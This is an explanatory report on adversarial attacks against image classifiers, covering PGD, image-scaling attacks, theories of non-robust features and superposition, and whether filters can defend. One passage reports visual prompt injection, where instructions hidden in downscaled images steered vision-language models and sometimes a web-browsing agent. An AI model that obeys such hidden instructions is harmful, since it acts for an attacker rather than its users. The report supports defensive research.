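# Can adversarial attacks on vision models be filtered out, or must the model be trained to resist them?

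## What an adversarial image is and what a filter could do about it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "truck" or "cat". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights) are learned from labelled pictures. Around 2013, researchers reported that a very slight, deliberately chosen change to a picture can make a network return a wrong label while a person still sees the original content. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

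Engineers can put a filter in front of the classifier, meaning any step that alters the picture before the classifier receives it, to try to remove the harmful change. Or they can alter the classifier itself, most often by adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked images that are generated anew against its current weights as training proceeds. A filter is appealing in practice because it leaves an expensive trained model unchanged.

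### Images, losses and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a dataset that much of this research uses, holds 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object. Each is 32 pixels high and 32 wide with three colour values per pixel, so one picture is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. The classifier f turns a list x into one probability per label and predicts the label with the highest probability.

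Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), which is large when a network with weights θ gives the correct label y a low probability for the image x. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the direction to adjust each weight to lower the loss. The gradient with respect to the image is computed the same way and gives how fast the loss rises with each of the image's 3,072 values. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this second gradient to change the image so that the loss rises.

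Without a limit, the attacker's task would be trivial, because they could paste in a picture of something else. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), which is the largest change the attacker may make. Under the l-infinity measure, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the l2 measure, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. A common l-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. These measures only roughly capture whether two images look the same to a person. For example, a slight rotation looks harmless but exceeds the budget.

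An attacker may want the model to give any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call the images that do this untargeted and targeted adversarial examples, respectively. Targeted examples are harder to make.

### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the simplest account of the weakness. A single-layer classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. In this example, a positive total means "cat". If an attacker can shift every value by ε in either direction, the best way to attack a cat picture is to lower each value whose weight is positive and raise each value whose weight is negative. Every shift then lowers the total. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, the total falls by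 ε × m × n.

With 3,072 values, weights of average size 0.02 and a budget of 8/255, the attack can lower the classifier's total by 0.0314 × 0.02 × 3,072, or about 1.9. If the classifier converts its total into a probability with the usual logistic function, a picture that it rated 80% likely to be a cat drops to 37%, even though no value has changed by more than about 3% of its range.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect here. If a coin flip decides the direction of each shift, the contributions mostly cancel. With weights all of size 0.02, the typical movement is about 0.035, some 55 times smaller than the movement an adversarial perturbation causes. A classifier can therefore work well on grainy images and still fail on an adversarial perturbation no larger than the grain.

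Goodfellow and his co-authors tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. At a budget of 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

Real networks are not linear, so the linear example describes them only partly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account by computing where a network's behaviour along a line through an image switches from one linear piece to the next. The original image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the network switched pieces more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The example still shows how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one, but it does not explain why training produces networks with so many exploitable directions. A rival account attributes these directions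 to non-robust features, which are patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse.

### Projected gradient descent

For a deep network nobody can read the best perturbation off the weights, so attackers search for it. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget, by adding to each value of x a random amount between −ε and +ε.
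2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the edge of the budget, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In one line, with Π for the clipping in step 4:

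xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) )

Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced the older fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε from the original image, without the random start. Taking several steps helps because the gradient changes as the image changes, so a pixel value that should increase at first may need to decrease later.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set the pattern that most later work follows. On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8 brightness steps and moved 2 steps at a time, repeating the move 7 times during training and 20 times in the hardest test. To check whether the search depended on where it started, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images, and each image's final losses fell in a narrow band. From this they conjectured that no attack using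 only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that the search might miss isolated, worse points. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

The usual yardstick for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the system still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack is part of the number. Mądry and his co-authors reported these figures for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, always at a budget of 8/255:

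| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a copy trained only on normal images | 86.0% |

The last two rows show transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds the image on one system and uses it unchanged on another. The bottom row alone would make the network look almost immune. Each figure is also an upper limit, since a better search could find adversarial examples that these runs missed. A defender has to show that no attack within the budget works, because the attacker needs only one success.

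### The filter and the pipeline

The filter g and the classifier f together form the pipeline that users interact with, f(g(x)), which filters the image x and then classifies the result. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that many proposed defences have this form, with a filter whose output stays close to its input. JPEG compression, blurring and rounding pixel values to fewer levels could each serve as g.

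A useful filter must change an attacked image enough that the classifier returns the right label again, while leaving clean images intact enough to be recognised. These requirements conflict. Blurring, for example, removes fine perturbations but also removes fine detail that the classifier may need to tell a cat from a dog.

The pipeline f(g(x)) is itself a function from images to labels, with its own loss and its own adversarial examples. These may differ from the adversarial examples of f alone, since the pipeline may correctly label an image that fools f and mislabel another that f gets right. Testing the pipeline on existing attacks against f therefore measures only how many of those attacks also fool the pipeline.

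### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole pipeline, including the filter and all weights. If the filter makes random choices, the attacker knows the probabilities but not the particular draw, and can average the attack's gradient over many draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). A grey-box attacker knows the classifier but not the filter. A black-box attacker can only send queries and see the outputs.

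Carlini and Wagner, who studied detectors that reject suspicious images, distinguished an attacker who is unaware of any defence from one who knows the defence's type and how it was trained but not its trained parameters. Both are grey-box attackers in this report, but the difference matters because only an attacker who knows that a defence exists has a reason to prepare for it. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces is called an adaptive attack.

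An attacker who doesn't know how a system preprocesses images can find out. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes a black-box attacker facing a deployed vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in text. The attacker cannot see how the system resizes, pads or crops its input, but can detect any cropping by placing high-contrast marks or short pieces of text near the borders of an image and asking the model what is there. If the preprocessing is fixed, an attacker has to work it out only once.

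### Attacks on the steps around the core

The attack described so far targets the model's learned weights and internal representations. A deployed system also decodes image files, resizes them and adjusts their colours, and each step can have its own flaw. The clearest case is the image-scaling attack, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) and demonstrated against commercial image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent.

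Classifiers usually accept one image size, often 224 × 224 pixels, so software shrinks larger pictures first. In an image-scaling attack, the full-size file looks like a cat to a person, but shrinking it produces a picture of a dog. The classifier then correctly labels the shrunken picture a dog, as a perfectly robust classifier would.

In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues traced the cause to the way common software shrinks images. The software computes each pixel of the small picture as a weighted average over a small window of the large one. If the picture shrinks by a factor β in each direction and the window is σ pixels wide, the software reads at most a fraction (σ/β)² of the original pixels. TensorFlow's default method had a window two pixels wide, so when it shrank a picture by a factor of five, it read at most 16% of the pixels. The attacker changes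 only those pixels, looking for the smallest change to the source picture that makes the shrunken result match the target picture within a small tolerance. In a study with 36 people, most attacked images went unnoticed once the shrinking factor exceeded five.

Area scaling is a remedy because it widens the window to match the shrinking factor and gives every pixel in it equal weight, so no small set of pixels controls the result. Quiring and colleagues then attacked this remedy with full knowledge of how it works. They could still force the target image through, but only by overwriting so much of the source (about half of the pixels in most cases, under one of their two methods) that the target was visible in every attacked picture. For systems that must keep a vulnerable scaling method, they proposed a filter that replaces each pixel the method will read with the median of its neighbours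 or with a randomly chosen neighbour. They called the result a "rare success" for defences in this field and credited it to the simple, well-defined structure of scaling. An engineer can check a resizing routine line by line, which nobody can do with millions of learned weights.

The median filter is less effective when an attacker exploits weaknesses in both the scaling step and the classifier. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, used the scaling step to hide an ordinary adversarial perturbation instead of a whole second picture. Their attack was black-box, using only the predicted label. With 20,000 queries per image and a fixed l2 budget, adjusted for image size, a standard attack on the classifier alone succeeded on 53% of ImageNet pictures. The version that also exploited scaling succeeded on 90%, and on 67% with the median filter in place. Hiding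 a whole second picture from this filter is hard because the attacker must change many medians by a large amount. An adversarial perturbation changes each median only slightly, which requires altering far fewer pixels. With the random filter, the attackers gained nothing from the scaling step, but ordinary adversarial examples against the classifier remained possible.

Scaling flaws also persist in newer systems. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that instructions hidden in images succeeded 84.5% of the time when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received the images after downscaling. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower danger. Its hidden text succeeded in 58.75% of cases across four commercial models under severe shrinking, but in only 6.85% at 224 × 224 pixels. The text changed what a web-browsing agent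 did in about 4% of cases.

### Three versions of the question

For attacks on the core, whether a filter can help is really three questions, which differ in who moves last and what the attacker knows:

- The attacker fixes the perturbation, and the defender applies a filter afterwards. This is the position of someone cleaning a collection of images that an attacker altered last year.
- The attacker does not know the filter, but may suspect that there is one, send queries, or build a perturbation meant to survive many possible filters.
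- The attacker knows the filter and optimises through it, running PGD on f(g(x)) instead of f(x).

In the linear example, the filter weakens an attack less when the attacker knows about it. Suppose every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, with signs that vary at random from pixel to pixel, and the filter replaces each 2 × 2 block of values with its average. Without the filter, a perturbation built for the bare classifier moved the score by 1.9. With the filter, neighbouring shifts partly cancel, and the same perturbation moves the score by about 0.48. An attacker who knows about the filter can move it by about 0.72 by shifting all four values in a block in the same direction, chosen according to the sign of the sum of the block's weights.

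An attacker who does not know whether the filter is there has to choose between these plans. Pixel-by-pixel shifts yield 1.9 without the filter and 0.48 with it, while block-by-block shifts yield 0.72 in both cases. The block plan is a small example of a robust attack, meaning its effect survives changes to the image such as filtering, compression or printing. The tradeoff is a weaker effect on an unfiltered system.

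## Why trained vision models respond to small perturbations

Ordinary training does not favour the shape of a cat's ear over a texture too faint for people to notice, as long as both predict the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that image datasets contain many such non-robust features, that networks learn to depend on them, and that attackers succeed by reversing them. If so, part of the weakness comes from the data, and a filter that removes the attacker's pattern may also remove features the classifier uses.

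### Robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for two classes, with the label y being +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, shifted and scaled so that its average over the dataset is 0 and its variance is 1. E is the average over images and their labels, and δ is a perturbation within the attacker's budget.

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ. On average, its sign agrees with the label.
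- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ. It still agrees with the label on average after the attacker has done their worst to every image.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the robust test for every γ ≥ 0. An attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a setting in which each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points. A version with only two numbers per picture shows why models learn non-robust features. Suppose a coarse measurement averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and an independent fine measurement averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After rescaling, the coarse measurement has a usefulness of 0.71 and the fine one 0.89, because the two classes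 overlap less on the fine one. The most accurate classifier multiplies each measurement by its class average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It labels 98.7% of pictures correctly.

An attacker allowed to move the pair of numbers by a distance of 0.25 can push a typical cat's fine measurement well past a typical dog's, which reduces accuracy to 1.3%. A classifier that uses only the coarse measurement gets 84.1% of clean pictures right, and 77.3% under the best attack of the same size. Ordinary training will not produce that classifier, because it is more than 14 points less accurate on clean pictures and ordinary training does not take accuracy under attack into account.

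### Rebuilding and relabelling the training images

Nobody can list the features in a real photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5, or about two brightness steps per value if spread evenly. To rebuild each training image, they started from an unrelated one and altered it over 1,000 gradient steps until the robust network's second-to-last layer gave nearly the same output for both images. The rebuilt image kept the original's label. Any pattern left over from the starting image could not predict that label, because they had picked the starting image without regard to it.

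They trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, without attacks, and tested it on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test set. As a control, they rebuilt the images again from the features of an ordinary network.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
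| Ordinary, rebuilt from the robust network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The new network was never trained on attacked images, so the change in the data alone raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller budget. Longer attacks, of up to 2,500 PGD steps, made little difference. However, this method still requires training a robust network to produce the images, and the new network loses much of that robustness.

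The same researchers then tried the reverse, a training set in which only non-robust features predict the label. They used PGD with an l2 budget of 0.5 to perturb each image until an ordinary network classified it as the next class on the list, then labeled it as that class, so a picture of a cat was labeled "deer". To a person, the pictures look unchanged and mislabeled. A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 43.7% of clean test images, where guessing would give 10%. When the researchers chose each wrong label at random instead of shifting it by one class, accuracy was 63.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine animal classes, accuracy was 64.4% with shifted labels and 87.9% with random ones.

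The version with shifted labels gives stronger evidence because visible content predicts the shifted label perfectly. Every cat is labeled "deer", so a network that learned from visible content would call clean cats deer. The new network gave such shifted answers on only 16.2% of the test images. When Ilyas and colleagues built the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the pattern reversed, with true labels on 5.8% of the test images and shifted labels on 65.5%. The perturbations against the ordinary network must therefore have contained something that also predicts labels in clean photographs.

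Their account also explains transfer attacks, since two networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. To check this, they trained five architectures on the images with shifted labels. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained network of that architecture.

### Features or faults

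In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on this work, with replies by its authors. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) posed the sharpest challenge by constructing perturbations that carry no usable features. Its attack lowers the target network's loss for the wrong label while keeping down the average loss that ten other networks give for the true label. The search therefore avoids directions that move networks in general toward the wrong label, such as "deer", and looks for directions specific to the target.

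With an l-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, standard targeted PGD fooled the target network 99.6% of the time and a freshly trained network 52.1%. Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target 98.6% of the time but the fresh network only 0.8%. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with his own perturbations, it failed. The network trained on them gave the true label to 2.5% of clean images and the shifted label to 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible content.

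His results for standard PGD also show that the original finding depends on the attack. Under the same l-infinity budget, a network trained on the PGD images gave the true label to 23.7% of clean images and the shifted label to 40.4%. The network still learned something from non-robust features, but they did not outweigh visible content as they had in the original experiment.

Nakkiran also constructed a dataset in which, he argued, non-robust features play no part. Every image is all black or all white (−1 or +1 on his scale), with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand an l-infinity perturbation of 0.9. He then trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 changed this network's answer on almost every test image. The network was robust if he stopped training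 after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the mislabelled images.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted both demonstrations in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. They said they had meant to claim only that repairing the faults would leave the adversarial examples that rely on useful features, not that faults cannot produce adversarial examples. They also pointed out that models could learn nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer, as their account of transfer predicts.

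Other commenters questioned whether the relabelled images isolate non-robust features. PGD might also slightly strengthen coarse, human-visible features, and if the wrong labels are random, even that creates a correlation that a new network can learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy in the random-label experiment. Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had designed the shifted-label version for this reason. In that version, robust features consistently indicate the wrong class, so learning them would lower accuracy on true labels. Their answer seems right, so 43.7% is a better measure of the effect on CIFAR-10 than 63.3%.

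A different objection, from Nakkiran, is that the definitions are empty, because for any robust feature one can define a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural images. Ilyas and colleagues concede part of this: the sum of a useful, robust quantity and a useless, fragile one meets their definition of a useful, non-robust feature. They reply that their experiments are a stricter test than the definitions, because an attack on such a mixture would flip only the useless part, and a network trained on the relabelled images would then learn nothing that helps on clean ones.

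*Adversarial Examples are Not Real Features* (Li et al., 2023) found that non-robust features are of little use in learning tasks other than the one that revealed them. They therefore look more like shortcuts for predicting labels than general knowledge about images. This distinction hardly matters for a filter placed in front of an ordinary classifier, because the classifier's task is to predict labels.

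So both kinds of adversarial example exist. An ordinary PGD attack finds perturbations that contain useful features, because nothing in the attack excludes them. An attacker can avoid those features and still fool the one network they target almost as often.

### More features than dimensions

Another line of work looks for the cause in how networks store what they learn. Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that a layer represents each learned feature as a direction v in the space of its activations. The layer's output h is then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present: h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … A later layer reads feature j by taking the inner product of h with vⱼ. With directions of length 1, this gives

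vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i.

Each feature's reading is exact if all the feature directions are at right angles, because the other features then add nothing to it. But a layer with d dimensions has room for only d such directions, and networks often need more. A ResNet-18 ImageNet classifier, for example, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and the unwanted amount that other features add to a reading is called interference. Interference usually stays small on natural images because most features are absent from any one image, but an attacker can create combinations of features that natural images do not contain.

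A layer can represent three features, A, B and C, as directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. Any two of these directions have an inner product of cos 120°, or −0.5. If an attacker raises A and B by 0.4 each, the reading of C changes by 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.4, although the attacker has not changed C directly. The directions of A and B add up to the opposite of C's, so the layer's output is the same as if C itself had fallen by 0.4, and no later layer can distinguish the two cases.

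In a large network the overlaps are smaller, but there are many more of them. If 100 features each have an inner product of −0.05 with C, raising each by 0.1 lowers C's reading by 0.5. These features may have nothing in common except the space they share, which would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise to people. This account is compatible with the linear explanation from Goodfellow and his co-authors, in which many small shifts add up, and it adds a reason why networks are more sensitive in some directions than others.

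### Tests of the superposition account

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied very small networks and proposed a link between superposition and adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended that work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They used a toy network that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the training data, the more features the network stores in those units, so the researchers could control superposition by varying rarity. They trained 30 such networks and attacked each with perturbations 10% as large as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per hidden unit, except for a dip where the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

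In the reverse test, adversarial training reduced the number of features that a toy network stored at a given level of rarity. In one comparison, an ordinary network had about twice the average interference of a robust one. Some robust networks withstood attacks better than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of feature directions seems to matter as well as their number.

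The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition in a full-size network without changing anything else. Gorton and Lewis took ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at several budgets. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's output as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. At equal sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpreted as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the account of Ilyas and colleagues offers one. A robust network that ignores non-robust features has fewer features to represent, which may make its activations easier to reconstruct.

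In the last stage of a ResNet18, PGD raised the average number of active dictionary features from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. The PGD increase is expected if attacks work through many interfering features at once, but it doesn't show that interference caused the wrong label.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner test, which the researchers first ran on artificial data. Each input consists of blocks of numbers, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The researchers can therefore recompute the correct label after an attack and rule out cases in which the perturbation changed the correct class. The network must pass the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

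For this network, the most efficient l2 perturbation for raising the score of class k over class j is proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ). Here W is the matrix that maps the input into the narrow layer, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. The perturbation changes the input number for a third class in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and wₖ − wⱼ. The perturbations that PGD found pointed in almost the direction given by the formula, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about zero for random directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each tested budget produced no adversarial examples.

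Attacks also transferred more often between networks that arranged their directions similarly. When the inputs for different classes varied independently, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Strong correlations among the inputs made the arrangements nearly identical, and 98% transferred. Superposition could then explain the relabelling experiment as well, since natural images have strong correlations and networks trained on them may end up with similar interference. Nakkiran's perturbations would then exploit an arrangement specific to one network.

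Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on real images and inserted a narrow layer before the final class scores. They measured whether overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would disturb the scores of classes other than the original and the target, but not how vulnerability changed with the layer's width. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10, one per class. The 2-dimensional network had only 58.7% clean accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the 10-dimensional one, so its correlation may be weak evidence about networks in use. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, narrowing the layer from 100 dimensions to 20 reduced clean accuracy by only about four points, and the correlation still rose from 0.34 to 0.61.

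Training can also make a layer effectively narrow when it wasn't designed to be. In transformers with 384 dimensions and no inserted layer, stronger weight decay (a common training penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions carrying most of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Removing superposition removed the adversarial examples in the artificial task, which is good evidence that superposition caused them there. This result is not good causal evidence for image classifiers, because attacks on the 10-dimensional CIFAR-10 network still succeeded even though its final layer had a dimension available for each class. Interference in earlier layers, non-robust features, or both could be responsible. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

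### What each account implies for a filter

In the two-number example, a filter that sets the fine measurement to zero works even against an attacker who knows about it. Accuracy under attack rises from 1.3% to 77.3%, but clean accuracy falls from 98.7% to 84.1%. If non-robust features are the main cause of adversarial examples, real filters should also lose clean accuracy as they gain robustness. The rebuilt CIFAR-10 images give a rough estimate of that loss, a drop from 95.3% to 85.4%, though some of it reflects an imperfect reconstruction. In the *Distill* discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that models can learn to classify images from their finest detail alone. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this result as further evidence of useful patterns that people cannot interpret, which a filter that smooths away fine detail would discard.

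How much accuracy a classifier loses when fragile features are removed depends on the data. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which ordinary training produces a fragile classifier although a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists. On such data, a filter could remove the fragile feature without reducing accuracy, provided that the classifier had learned to work without that feature. A filter could instead try to restore the feature's original pattern, but it would have to infer that pattern from the parts of the image that the attacker could not change much.

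The superposition account implies that filtering would reduce clean accuracy less, but that the weakness would be harder to remove. Interference attacks use combinations of features that natural images rarely contain, so a filter that blocked only those combinations would have little effect on clean accuracy. But it would not change the weights that cause the interference. In the example with three directions, if a filter halves every change the attacker makes, trying to raise A and B by 0.4 lowers C's reading by 0.2 instead of 0.4, but A and B still interfere with C exactly as before. An attacker who knows the filter will look for changes to the image that pass through it and still raise A and B. Whether any filter could block every such change is a theoretical question, but only different weights or more dimensions would remove the interference itself.

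Faults specific to one network, like those Nakkiran exploited, carry no useful signal, so removing them should not reduce accuracy on clean images. They also rarely carry over to other networks. Placing a filter in front of an unchanged classifier does not remove the classifier's faults, and an attacker with access to both can search for them again.

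## What theory says about putting a filter in front of a model

A four-step proof shows that a filter can block every change an attacker makes if images of different classes lie far enough apart, even when the attacker knows the whole pipeline. But nobody can build this filter for real photographs, so the practical question is how much data, computation or structure in the images a workable substitute would need.

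### Returning the nearest natural image

A natural image is one the system might receive when no attacker is involved. Suppose an engineer has a complete list of natural images, and any two of them from different classes are more than 2ε apart. The filter finds the image on the list closest to its input and passes that image to the classifier. Let x be a natural image, x′ the attacker's version of it, and z the image the filter returns.

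1. The budget keeps x′ within ε of x.
2. Since x is on the list, the closest image on the list is at least as close to x′ as x is. So z lies within ε of x′.
3. By the triangle inequality, z lies within 2ε of x.
4. Every natural image of another class lies more than 2ε from x, so z has the same class as x.

A classifier that labels every natural image correctly will therefore label z correctly, no matter how fragile it is on images outside the list.

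The filter can fail even when the classifier's average accuracy is high. Suppose the classifier mislabels one cat picture in a thousand, and one of those mislabelled pictures lies slightly less than 2ε from x. The attacker can move x just over halfway towards it, and if no other natural image is closer, the filter returns the mislabelled picture.

Assuming a complete list is a bigger problem, because an engineer has only a finite collection of images, and a new photograph will not be among them. If the closest stored image of the right class is at distance r from x, the same argument puts z within 2ε + r of x, so the classes must be more than 2ε + r apart. When x and that stored image are photographs of different dogs, r is usually far larger than any attack budget in use. A practical filter of this kind therefore needs a model of what natural images look like in general, and that model's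 errors replace r in the condition.

### A robust pipeline is a robust classifier

A filter g followed by a classifier f is itself a classifier, f(g(x)), so if the pipeline resists every attack within the budget, it is a robust classifier. Conversely, any robust classifier h can be turned into a filter for an ordinary classifier f. The filter stores one image of each class that f classifies correctly, such as one truck and one cat. For each input x, it computes h(x) and passes f the stored image of that class. The pipeline then gives the same label as h on every input, although f has not changed.

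The best robust accuracy that any filter can achieve in front of a model f equals the best that any classifier can achieve, provided that f returns each label for at least one image. If no classifier can exceed 60% robust accuracy under some attack, then no filter can raise a pipeline above 60% under that attack either.

Even if the filter must keep its output close to the input, instead of replacing the picture with a stock image, the conclusion barely changes when f is fragile. The filter can compute h(x) and then run PGD against f to find a tiny change to x that makes f return that label. Such attacks almost always succeeded against the ordinary network in Nakkiran's experiments, and a defender could use the same weakness to make f return the right answer.

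In both constructions the filter contains a complete robust classifier, so using a filter saves no work. A filter saves work only if it is easier to build than h, and several theorems limit how much easier it can be.

### How many training images robustness needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a two-class task in which each image is a list of d numbers. The images in one class form a bell-shaped cloud around a point θ, and those in the other form one around −θ. The length of θ is √d, so its numbers average about 1 in size, and the noise in each number of an image has standard deviation σ. The learner does not know θ.

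If σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), one labelled image is enough to learn, with high probability, a classifier with at most 1% error on clean images. Keeping the error under attack to 1% takes more images. For l-infinity budgets ε up to 1/4, averaging ε²√d labelled images, up to a constant factor, is enough. Schmidt and colleagues also proved a nearly matching lower bound. If θ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and σ is a constant times d^(1/4), any learning algorithm with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d images has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is close to chance when d is large.

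The linear example from earlier explains the gap. Suppose d = 150,528, the number of values in a 224 × 224 colour image, with class averages of ±1 in each value and σ = 10. A learner with one labelled image can use it as the list of weights. Each weight is then mostly noise, but the noise cancels out over 150,528 values, and the classifier labels more than 99.9% of clean images correctly. An attacker lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, where the noise does not cancel. At ε = 0.25, the classifier labels almost no images correctly. If the learner averages ten labelled images instead, the noise in each weight shrinks by a factor of about three, and accuracy under the same attack rises above 99.9%.

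The lower bound applies to every procedure that turns training images into a function from images to labels, and a filter followed by a classifier is such a function. All labelled images count toward the bound's sample size, whether the engineer used them for the classifier or the filter. A filter could still help by adding data that the classifier never had. Keeping the filter secret would not help in this theoretical setting, since the attack in the proof uses one fixed perturbation per class and does not depend on the classifier.

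Schmidt and colleagues then found a kind of data for which a simple filter removes the need for extra training images. Every number in an image is now +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. One training image is again enough for good clean accuracy, but a linear classifier still needs many more to become robust, on the order of ε²d up to a logarithmic factor. A filter can first replace each number with +1 if it is zero or more and with −1 otherwise. No perturbation smaller than 1 can change a sign, so the filter restores the original image exactly, and one training image is enough for robustness too.

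MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, comes close to this case because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. When Schmidt and colleagues added only a thresholding step to a network for MNIST, its robustness at a budget of 0.1 was close to the best then known.

### Rounding pixel values

*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) examines how far this success extends. Pixel discretisation replaces each pixel with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. Examples include thresholding, which uses two entries, and rounding to eight brightness levels.

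If no pixel value lies within ε of the boundary between two codebook entries, an attacker cannot change the filter's output. This condition is plausible for MNIST. With the entries 0 and 1, the boundary is at 0.5, so a budget of 0.3 cannot push a pixel at 0.1 across it. A pixel at 0.3 can cross with a change of slightly more than 0.2, and the filter turns that into a change of 1 by giving the classifier a 1 instead of a 0.

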